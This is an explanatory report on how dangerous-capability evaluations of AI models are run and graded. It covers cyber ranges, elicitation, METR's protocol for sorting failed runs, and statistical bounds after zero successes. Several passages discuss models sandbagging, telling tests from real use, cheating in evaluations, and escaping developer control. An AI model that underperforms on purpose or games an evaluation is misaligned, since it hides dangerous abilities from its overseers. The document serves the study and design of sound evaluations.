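# Verdicts and independent grading in dangerous-capability evaluations of AI

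## What a dangerous-capability evaluation is and how it reaches a verdict

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help a person cause severe harm, or cause it without a person directing each step. The usual subjects are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and sometimes during training. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also run them.

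The tests measure what a model can do. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as a potential for harm. Whether harm follows also depends on who uses the model, where, and what filters are in place. Whether the model behaves as its makers intend is a separate question. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, points out that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous because it will also obey a malicious user.

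The results matter because they can lead to further assessment of a model or stronger safeguards. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the firms specify a point at which a model may need these measures, and must then determine from evidence whether a given model has reached it.

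### From threat model to decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation goes from a threat model to a capability threshold, then to a proxy task, elicitation, runs, grading, a verdict, and finally a decision on safeguards. AISI's 2026 tests of OpenAI's Astra models on a simulated company network can illustrate each step.

A threat model describes who might cause what harm, how they would do it, and what obstacles they face today. CSIS recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome, the actor and the actor's existing resources, the bottleneck the model removes, and the resulting change in speed, scale or required expertise. It also recommends specifying which obstacles remain and whether defenders benefit from the same ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.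 In one of the company's cyber scenarios, a lone attacker uses a model to hack military or industrial systems.

The capability threshold defines that worry as a level of ability. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still applying this April 2025 wording in late October 2026. The wording contains no numbers, so somebody must judge what counts as "many", "hardened"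 and "new" before a test can help show whether a model has reached a threshold.

Testing whether a model meets the threshold by letting it attack a real power company would be irresponsible, so evaluators build a proxy task, a safe task that stands in for the dangerous one. In cybersecurity the most elaborate proxies are ranges. AISI describes its own as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities, built by experts. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts on an attacker's machine with network access but no login credentials. It has to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and prove it by recovering the password hash (the scrambled form in which a computer stores a password) of the built-in Administrator account. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero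 Energy* (2026) adds that the builders planted no route to that goal, so the range comes closer to testing the "new attack strategies" half of the Critical threshold than an exercise with a planted solution would.

The range is still only a proxy for a real network. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching, no cloud services and no real users, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' credential defenses for technical reasons, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). How well a proxy predicts results on the real task is an open problem. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes scoring how similar tasks are to one another and trusting a proxy only after it has predicted results on similar tasks it was not fitted to, with an R² above, say, 0.25. (R² is the share of variation in the results that the prediction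 accounts for.) Even if a proxy meets this modest threshold, evaluators still have to extrapolate from it, because they may not run the truly dangerous task.

The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the strongest performance a model can give through prompting, tools, further training or a larger budget. OpenAI aims to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could extract. It therefore commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest-capability settings and with the best scaffolding available (the tools, memory and control logic around a model, also called its harness). If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights, testers should also retrain the model, because an attacker could. AISI likewise tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled.

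Evaluators then run the model on the same task several times, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on another. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 completed runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

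Grading means deciding whether a given run counts as a success. This takes judgment even on Zero Energy, where the model either has the right password hash or doesn't. GPT-6 Astra's "11 out of 11" leaves out a twelfth run, which AISI excluded after an infrastructure fault cut it short. AISI also let the successes stand although a misconfigured router had allowed the models to reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. It disclosed the error and described the starting position as one of "assumed compromise". Both decisions seem reasonable, but most proxy tasks have less clear criteria for success than a password hash.

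The verdict is the conclusion someone draws about the threshold from all the graded results. At OpenAI, a Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The automated tests in the report have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. The panel weighs these together with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert attackers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that Astra met the Critical threshold. The Zero Energy results, which AISI published three months later, support the same conclusion.

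The last step is to decide on safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a High model needs sufficient safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard. The verdict alone does not determine whether a model is released. A Critical model may be released if its safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI did release Astra.

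### Ruled in, ruled out, inconclusive

"Pass" and "fail" are ambiguous in dangerous-capability evaluations. A model that recovers the administrator's hash has passed, as a student passes an exam, but a safety officer may call the same run a failure because the model has turned out to be dangerous. A headline that a model "failed its cyber evaluation" could therefore mean that the model can hack or that it can't.

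Three other terms avoid this. A capability is *ruled in* when the evidence shows that the model reaches the threshold, and *ruled out* when the evidence shows that it does not. When the evidence supports neither conclusion, the verdict is *inconclusive*.

Inconclusive verdicts are common, and companies act on them. In August 2026, before settling Astra's status, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level because preliminary results were so strong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had not classified the model as Critical, but had tightened security and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because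 testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

OpenAI's list of outcomes matches the three terms only loosely. The closest outcome to "inconclusive" is a request for a deep dive, which postpones the verdict. The list has no outcome for a deep dive whose results are also unclear.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A third verdict is needed because success on a task is stronger evidence about a model's abilities than failure is. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can set lower bounds on what a model can do but not upper bounds. If a model completes a task, it is able to do that task, even if it fails on a later attempt. If it doesn't complete the task, inability is only one of several possible explanations.

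A success is valid only if the model used the ability in question, not a leaked answer or a flaw in the test. Even a valid success proves only what the model did. Given the router error, the Zero Energy runs show that the Astra models can go from a foothold inside a hardened network to control of its most sensitive part, but not that they could have gained the foothold. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned, in remarks that Help Net Security reported, against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. Ruling a capability in therefore also requires an inference from the proxy test to the real world, though a smaller one than ruling it out does.

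A failed run can have at least six causes: the model lacks the ability, the elicitation was too weak, the model refused, the task was broken, the testers made too few attempts, or the model underperformed on purpose.

Weak elicitation is the most clearly documented source of error. Barnett and Thiergart cite the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write past the end of a program's allotted memory. With new scaffolding from a project named Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. Treating the 5% as a measure of the model's ability would have understated it by a factor of fourteen or more.

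A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the capability in question. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against industrial control equipment, and the model stalled in the ordinary office network that came first. The run therefore gave almost no evidence about its skill with industrial controls, as AISI noted and The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported. A month later a newer version completed the same simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Because the version had changed, this does not prove that the earlier one could have done it, but it does show that a failed result can quickly become outdated.

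The April version's success rate on a different range, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, was also three in ten. At that rate, testers who stop after three attempts will see no success about a third of the time. How many failures it takes to show that a model lacks a capability is a separate statistical question. The token budget also affects the result. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving when the models reached that limit.

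Once noticed, refusals and broken equipment are easier to deal with than deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. A tester can use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or rerun a crashed attempt, and evaluators have rules for sorting such failures from informative ones. But a model that hides an ability well leaves the same record as a model without it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI prescribes finding elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging, or else assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

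Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations could in principle rule out a capability when the danger is misuse by people, because evaluators then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do. Evaluators may have advantages the attacker lacks, such as a version without safety training or the means to retrain the model, provided nobody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that actual evaluations fell well short of this. They see no such route for a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, since it might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out. On this argument, a capability can be ruled out only for a particular actor making a particular level of effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's lack of any success on Zero Energy therefore rules out very little by itself. Even Astra's successes establish only a minimum level of capability, and AISI, as quoted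 in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, thinks the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it has shown.

OpenAI accepts the general point, describing any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Yet it also allows its panel to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold when the automated scores stay below their indicative levels. These positions are consistent only if those levels are far enough below the real threshold to allow for any gains that better elicitation might later produce. Some developers make this margin explicit as a "safety buffer" by setting a warning level that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one such framework 50% for its elicitation because the developer acknowledged the need for conservatism but never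 justified its claim that its testers match the efforts of real attackers. A jump from 5% to 71% suggests that a buffer may have to be very wide.

### Who elicits, who grades, who decides

A dangerous-capability evaluation involves three jobs that accounts often merge. The first is elicitation, or trying to make the model succeed. The second is grading, or judging which runs count. The third is deciding whether the model has reached the threshold and then what to do about it.

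On Zero Energy, AISI did both the eliciting and the grading, and had no power to decide what OpenAI would do with its models. Within OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses capability levels and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The group "may" review the determinations. OpenAI has thus partly separated testing from deciding. Its framework provides for outside evaluators when the company judges that a release warrants deeper testing and they are available, but it does not require different people to do the eliciting and the grading.

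Having the same people elicit a model's performance and grade it might matter because they may have a stake in how a doubtful run is counted, as may people whose employer wants to release the model. If these people also decide the verdict, a mistake or bias in the grading can affect the decision on safeguards without anyone else having looked at the runs.

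## METR's 2024 protocol for handling failures and unresolved results

In March 2024 the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) published rules for deciding which failed runs count against a model and what to conclude when the results don't settle the question. The rules are in an example protocol and a set of elicitation guidelines. The protocol covers only AI systems that carry out harmful tasks from start to finish without people as the bottleneck. METR warns that the protocol would miss a model that is dangerous because it gives good advice to someone engineering a pandemic, but considers much of the elicitation guidance useful for other dangers.

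METR wanted a procedure that a small team could complete in about a month on a budget of a few million dollars. It also wanted developers to be able to commit to the procedure in advance and outsiders to be able to check the work. It therefore tried to write rules that left as little as possible to the judgment of a few people.

### Eliciting on one set of tasks, testing on another

Evaluators first divide their tasks into a development set and a test set. On the development set, they can do whatever raises the model's performance, such as fine-tuning it, rewriting the prompt, adding tools, or reading the failures and trying again. At a minimum, METR wants the model to be able to reason in writing, use a command line, and keep track of a task too long for its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). The evaluators run the model on the test set only after this work is done.

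The split between development and test tasks keeps evaluators from supplying the ability they are trying to measure. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, a July 2024 podcast interview, METR's founder told Daniel Filan that a prompt that helps on a wide range of tasks is fair, because anyone could leave it in place permanently. A hint that helps on one task is more doubtful, because the evaluator may have done some of the thinking. Barnes would like the test tasks to differ from the development tasks about as much as the real danger differs from the test tasks. If elicitation developed on the first set also works on the test tasks, there is some reason to expect the score to carry over to the real world. The 2024 task suite did not yet meet this standard, and the protocol lists it as a planned improvement.

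The protocol also sets the minimum token budget for each task at twice what a person's labor would cost.

### Spurious, real and tradeoff failures

After the test runs, someone reads the transcript of every run that scored below the maximum and records why the model fell short. The guidelines divide these causes into three kinds.

A *spurious* failure has nothing to do with the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes it on almost any task, but it can greatly change the score. For example, the agent software may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds, submitted an unchecked answer with most of its budget unspent, or stopped to wait for approval from a person who doesn't exist. METR requires evaluators to deal with every spurious failure on the test set. They can fix the cause and run the task again, patch the mistake by hand and let the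 run continue, or count the run as a success.

A *real* failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. For example, the model may misunderstand a difficult technical idea or fail to use something it read earlier. Evaluators should make a good-faith effort to reduce such failures on the development set, but any that occur on the test set remain in the results.

A *tradeoff* failure is easy to fix on one task, but the fix might hurt performance on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it finishes, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on other tasks. Evaluators can either patch tradeoff failures on the test set as if they were spurious, or work on at least the five most important types before testing and leave the rest uncorrected.

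METR offers some tests for judging whether a failure caused by a model's habits is spurious or real. If it is spurious, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct the mistake, and the mistake should recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, a model might always assume that tasks are easier than they are, which a little training could fix. But if its guesses are too high on some tasks and too low on others, the model is bad at estimating, and METR counts that as a real limitation.

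A model can get credit for something it didn't do because the score is meant to predict what somebody could get out of the model with moderate effort, and METR didn't want evaluators to have to make all of that effort themselves. Barnes also argued to Filan that if every task fails for the same easily fixed reason, the evaluators learn nothing about what would stop the model next. When her team tested an early GPT-4, the model was bad at using web pages, so a person stood in for the browser, describing pages and clicking where the model asked. With that obstacle and a few others removed, the model still failed at something else, which is better evidence of inability than the first failure.

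### An invented example

Suppose evaluators run a model ten times on one test task. It succeeds three times and refuses twice, the agent software crashes once, and in the other four runs the model makes reasoning errors that nobody knows how to prevent. Suppose also that the developer has promised to add stronger safeguards if the model's true success rate on this task is 70% or more.

The two refusals and the crash are spurious. The table gives the score before the sorting and under three ways of handling those runs afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval calculated by a standard exact method. (A confidence interval is the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the results.)

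| Treatment of the two refusals and the crash | Successes | Score | 95% interval | Verdict at a 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% | Ruled out |
| Exclude them | 3 of 7 | 43% | 10–82% | Inconclusive |
| Fix and re-run them; two then succeed | 5 of 10 | 50% | 19–81% | Inconclusive |
| Count them as successes | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% | Inconclusive |

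The evaluators would have ruled the capability out because of a crash and two refusals, but after the sorting they can't rule it out, whichever treatment they choose.

The treatments differ in accuracy, though. Counting all three runs as successes is easy and cautious, but it probably overstates the model's success rate, since the model succeeded in only three of the seven runs in which it got a fair chance. If the repaired runs succeeded at that same rate, the score would be about 43%. The interval in the last row is also calculated as if the three assumed successes had been observed. Re-running is the best option when evaluators have the resources to do it.

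### When the interval includes the threshold

METR's threshold applies to a score for the whole suite of tasks. The protocol groups tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with level 0 covering one to four minutes, level 1 four to sixteen minutes, and so on, each level four times as long as the one before. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get a total, *L*. They then convert it into a "horizon" in hours:

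*H* = 4^*L* / 60

In one of the protocol's examples, a model succeeds on 100% of level 0 tasks, then 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the next four levels, and 0% on the top two. These rates sum to about 3.3, and the model's horizon is about 1.7 hours. METR judged that a model with a horizon of under one hour was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then scaled it up fourfold. METR called this bound very conservative.

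If a developer's safety argument depends on being 95% confident that the model is below some threshold, but the 95% interval includes that threshold, the protocol gives evaluators two options. They can rerun all the tasks as many times as it takes to bring the whole interval below the threshold, or they can treat the model as above it.

This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is safe. A developer that runs out of time or money can't claim safety just because nobody demonstrated the danger. However, "treat as above" is a rule about precautions and doesn't establish that the model has the capability.

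METR allows evaluators to run more tests but requires them to correct for early stopping, without specifying how. If evaluators check the interval after every round and stop as soon as it looks good, they have more chances to get a favorable result by luck, so the chance of a false "below" rises above the stated 5%.

A 95% confidence level may be too low when the possible harm is a catastrophe, and METR allows that some capabilities may call for a higher one. It defends 95% by arguing that a model that passes by luck is probably only just above the threshold, and that most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place. More runs don't reduce that uncertainty. This argument seems right, but it also means that the confidence level is weak evidence of how safe the model is.

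Average success rates are harder to apply to other dangers. METR chose them because most of its tasks are routine steps, dozens of which an autonomous system would have to chain together, and a model that succeeds at each step one time in ten would almost never complete the chain. For a task such as building a biological weapon, one success in many attempts might be enough. The protocol's FAQ suggests giving the model perhaps ten times the budget in such cases and letting it decide how to spread its attempts. It advises against a threshold of "at least one success", because the result would vary too much by chance and a developer could repeat the evaluation until it got the result it wanted.

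METR thought that when a model crossed the first threshold, the right response would often be to pause and build better tests, rather than adopt the most expensive safeguards straight away. Because a developer under pressure could design the new tests to get the result it wanted, METR asked for independent experts to scrutinize them.

### Limits on the evaluators' discretion

Evaluators have a lot of discretion to adjust a score when they read transcripts and sort failures, and several of METR's rules restrict how they use it.

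Under METR's 2024 protocol, exclusions and re-runs must not lower the total score. Evaluators remove runs because something unrelated to the model's ability went wrong, so removing them should leave the score the same or raise it. If the score drops significantly, METR regards that as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. Runs can also succeed spuriously, as when a bug in the grading code accepts a wrong answer, but METR makes these successes harder to exclude. Evaluators may change and re-run a task because of a spurious success only if there is a clear bug in the code, or if people who repeat the task find it much easier than the first human testers did. To exclude a task because the model memorized the solution, they need more specific evidence than a surprisingly high score, such as long verbatim passages from a published answer.

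A third party can then check the work from the transcripts. The evaluators must explain in writing every run they count as a failure, and the reviewer confirms that they had a legitimate reason to leave it as one. It might be a real failure that the evaluators tried but could not fix on the development set, or a kind of failure that never appeared in that set.

The evaluators also have to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. They don't have to claim that no such improvement exists, because METR accepts that another team might find one within a week by trying a hundred strategies. Ideally, another team tries to beat the result, and someone later compares the projected performance with what the model achieves. A further check uses a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained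 not to show its abilities unless the password is given. If the elicitation is good, the lock should not change the final score.

METR put less weight on keeping the test tasks secret. A developer that wants a low score doesn't need to know the tasks, because a model trained as a chat assistant will do badly at long autonomous work unless somebody tries to elicit that ability. Outsiders therefore need to verify the elicitation effort. METR lists three ways to do so. Outside evaluators can do all the elicitation themselves, they can check the developer's report, or the developer can publicly state that it did its best, in the hope that a whistleblower would speak up if that were false. The third is much weaker than the other two.

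The rules do not require different people to elicit and to grade. One team can do the elicitation, sort its own failures and calculate the score, and the outside checks come afterwards. Most of the restrictions make it hard for a developer to understate what its model can do, but they do less to stop an evaluator from overstating it by classing too many failures as spurious. A bias towards overstatement is probably better than the reverse in a safety test.

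### METR's caveats and the sorting in use

METR published the guidelines as version 0.1 of a "beta". At the time, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method, and had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are natural groups or respond to fixes as expected. It called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". METR also warned that detecting and correcting failures takes a lot of labor, and that evaluators can understate the model's capability by classing a fixable failure as real, or overstate it by classing a real limitation as spurious. Some weaknesses never show up as distinct failures. A technique that made the model reason slightly better everywhere would raise its score, but evaluators could not tell from any transcript that it was missing.

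Later in 2024, METR sorted the failures of OpenAI's GPT-4o this way, after running the model ten times on each of 77 tasks. Human annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classed 78 of these mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs, so about half of the failures seemed fixable by general means.

METR then tested a fix for one kind of failure. In ten failed runs, spread over five tasks, the model had jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning didn't support. METR considered this easy to fix, because the weaker GPT-4 Turbo had recognized such a jump in all 20 cases METR showed it. The staff rewound each run to the mistake, had the model retry that step until it produced an action without the fault, and let it continue. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. In three of the other six, the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

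Ten hand-picked runs are a small sample, but they are the most direct evidence available on METR's shortcut of counting spurious failures as successes. Four of the runs succeeded after repair, compared with none if all had been left as failures and ten if all had been counted as successes. METR made no such repairs in GPT-4o's main scores, so it was using the sorting of failures to estimate how far those scores might understate the model's ability, rather than to correct them as its guidelines prescribe.

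### OpenAI's o1

The method was harder to apply to OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer. In 2024, METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini on its suites of autonomy and AI research tasks. It found that they did not outperform the best public model it had already evaluated, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

METR had access to the models for only about ten days. A little work on the scaffold had already raised their performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. The models' reasoning and planning also seemed strong. This evidence suggested that the scores were too low, but not by how much.

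The protocol's rule for unresolved results would not have helped much here, because METR's doubt was about elicitation. More runs narrow a confidence interval by reducing the effect of random variation, but repeating them with the same inadequate scaffold would only have produced a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The evaluators' declaration is more relevant. A team that has just seen large gains from a few days' work can hardly declare that it knows of no easy way to improve the score. Under the protocol's logic, the cautious course would then be to treat the model as above any threshold it might plausibly reach with better elicitation. However, METR could only recommend this approach to developers, and OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024.

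The American and British AI safety institutes had similar trouble with o1 that December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The early version they tested had problems calling tools and formatting its output. Their procedure resembled METR's. Staff ran the model on a development set, read the results, adjusted prompts and environments, and then ran the full evaluation. Problems remained, so they went back to the development set and then ran the full evaluation again.

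Even so, the results were uneven. On a public set of 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% with ten attempts at each, while the best older model solved 35%. On UK AISI's challenges at the "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% and the best older model solved 90%. METR's guidelines treat low scores on relatively easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation, and worse basic skills than older models, such as tool use, as a sign that elicitation is unfinished. The gap could also be due to chance or a real weakness, and the report doesn't establish which. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find techniques that would further improve the model's performance. They also noted that they had spent much less on each task than human labor would have cost, whereas METR's protocol calls for spending at least twice the labor cost.

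### How METR's practice has changed

METR still reads failed runs, but it now relies less on correcting the score and more on checking whether any plausible correction would change the conclusion. Its November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example. METR now fits a curve to a model's results to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. For this model the estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

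When the staff reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of the model, they found some tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Excluding seven such tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Under the 2024 guidelines, METR would have repaired these failures or credited them, but it kept the lower figure as its main result and reported the higher one beside it. It warned that a review of failures alone is "a highly biased procedure", since nobody looks for lucky successes. The same exclusions also raised the older GPT-5's score by about 28%, so they didn't alter the comparison between the two models.

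METR could tolerate this uncertainty because the model seemed far from dangerous. It projected that OpenAI's models might at worst reach a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and judged that even 20 hours would fall short of what the dangers would require. A correction of 46 minutes hardly matters with a margin that large. But for a model close to the level of concern, how a few failures are classified could again decide the verdict.

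The other large change is that METR asks developers for information it can't get from testing. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques known to improve performance drastically, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results. This addresses the weakness the o1 episode exposed, because a developer's staff may know how to get the best out of a new model long before outsiders do. METR assumed these statements were true and did not independently verify them. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and made no changes to its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information.

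METR has also tried other scaffolds to see whether its own was limiting the model's performance. OpenAI's Codex scaffold did considerably worse on METR's tasks, although the comparison was not exact. For a set of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR reported spending only about one working day on elicitation for each, and said that a different scaffold might improve their performance substantially.

Access has improved since o1. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI's guide to setting up the Codex harness. But the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, and better access does not remove that problem.

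METR (2025) widened its scope by announcing periodic company-wide assessments of the risk that a developer's AI systems escape its control. These use capability tests as one source of evidence, alongside real-world effects and information from the company. METR's current guidance, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also covers whether a developer's internal AI agents could do serious harm undetected and whether training may be hiding evidence of worse behavior. METR still evaluates individual models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

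## How much a test with no successes can prove

METR's protocol compares an interval for the model's success rate with a threshold. When a model never succeeds, the observed rate is zero, but the upper end of the interval is above zero because a model that can succeed may still fail every attempt by chance. For example, a model that succeeds one time in twenty will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Evaluators can calculate the highest success rate reasonably compatible with a row of failures. This limits errors due to chance but doesn't correct for a poor test.

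### The upper bound after zero successes

Suppose a model has the same unknown chance *p* of succeeding each time it attempts a task, and no attempt affects another. It fails one run with probability 1 − *p* and fails all of *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the less likely an unbroken row of failures becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

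(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A test with no successes can rule out, at 95% confidence, any success rate that would produce zero successes less than 5% of the time. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) notes that this is the zero-success case of an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
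| 10 | 25.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many runs. At $168 each, the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 299 runs would cost about $50,000.

The 95% means that evaluators who always calculate the bound this way will set it below the true rate at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular model's true rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the evaluators knew before the test.

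### Three verdicts from two bounds

To reach a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold rate. Evaluators also need a lower bound, which is the rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. The rule is then:

- If the upper bound is below the threshold, the evidence rules the capability out.
- If the lower bound is above the threshold, the evidence rules it in.
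- Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive.

With a threshold of 10%, four possible results come out as follows.

| Successes | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 13.9% | Inconclusive |
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 7.2% | Ruled out |
| 1 of 40 | 0.1% | 11.3% | Inconclusive |
| 5 of 20 | 10.4% | 45.6% | Ruled in |

These are one-sided bounds, each with a 5% chance of error. A two-sided 95% interval, like those in the earlier METR example, allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so it is wider. For 5 successes in 20, it runs from 8.7% to 49.1%, which would make the last verdict inconclusive. Evaluators should therefore choose the kind of bound before they see the results.

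A model well below the threshold can also get an inconclusive verdict. In a test of 40 runs, only zero successes rules the capability out. A model with a true rate of 5% will have zero successes 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 1% will have zero 67% of the time. The test would therefore fail to clear a third of models whose true rate is a tenth of the threshold. A test needs 46 runs to be able to rule the capability out after one success, and 61 after two.

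The threshold should depend on how many attempts an attacker can make. After 299 failures with no successes, the success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker with one attempt would have about a 1% chance of success, but one who could automate 100 attempts and recognize a success would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats the ruling-out half of this rule as a one-sided hypothesis test. Evaluators start by assuming that the model's rate is at or above the threshold, and they may reject that assumption only if it would make the results too unlikely. The paper also derives power curves, which give the chance that a test of a given size will rule out a capability that is absent.

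After applying these tools to published results, they conclude that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered, meaning that the evaluators ran too few trials to support the policy claims made alongside them. Whether this criticism holds depends on the success rate that each policy claim implies has been ruled out. Twenty failures in a row are enough to rule out a 15% success rate but far too few to rule out 1%. A negative finding from an underpowered test may still be correct.

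### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

Evaluators can use fewer runs by deciding after each one whether to continue. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, does this by comparing two specified success rates. Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a dangerous rate of 10% from a safe rate of 2%, with about a 5% chance of mistaking either rate for the other. They keep a running score that starts at zero.

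Each failure adds 0.085 to the score, the natural logarithm of 0.98/0.90, because failure is slightly more likely at the safe rate. Each success subtracts 1.609, the logarithm of 0.10/0.02. The evaluators rule the capability out when the score reaches +2.94, the logarithm of 0.95/0.05, and rule it in when it falls to −2.94. If there are no successes, they can stop after 35 runs. Otherwise, they need about 19 more failures to offset each success.

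A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error rates would need 89 runs. If the model's true rate is 2%, the sequential test needs a little over 50 on average. This agrees with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who report up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The saving depends on how far the true rate is from the rates being compared. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 78% fewer trials in a different setting, checking whether a software agent has become worse after an update. It also uses three verdicts, because too few runs may leave a tester unable to tell a real decline from noise.

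Wald's test works poorly when the true rate lies between the two rates it compares. If the true rate is about 5%, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, and it is about equally likely to reach either limit first. Evaluators should set a maximum number of runs and return an inconclusive verdict if they reach it.

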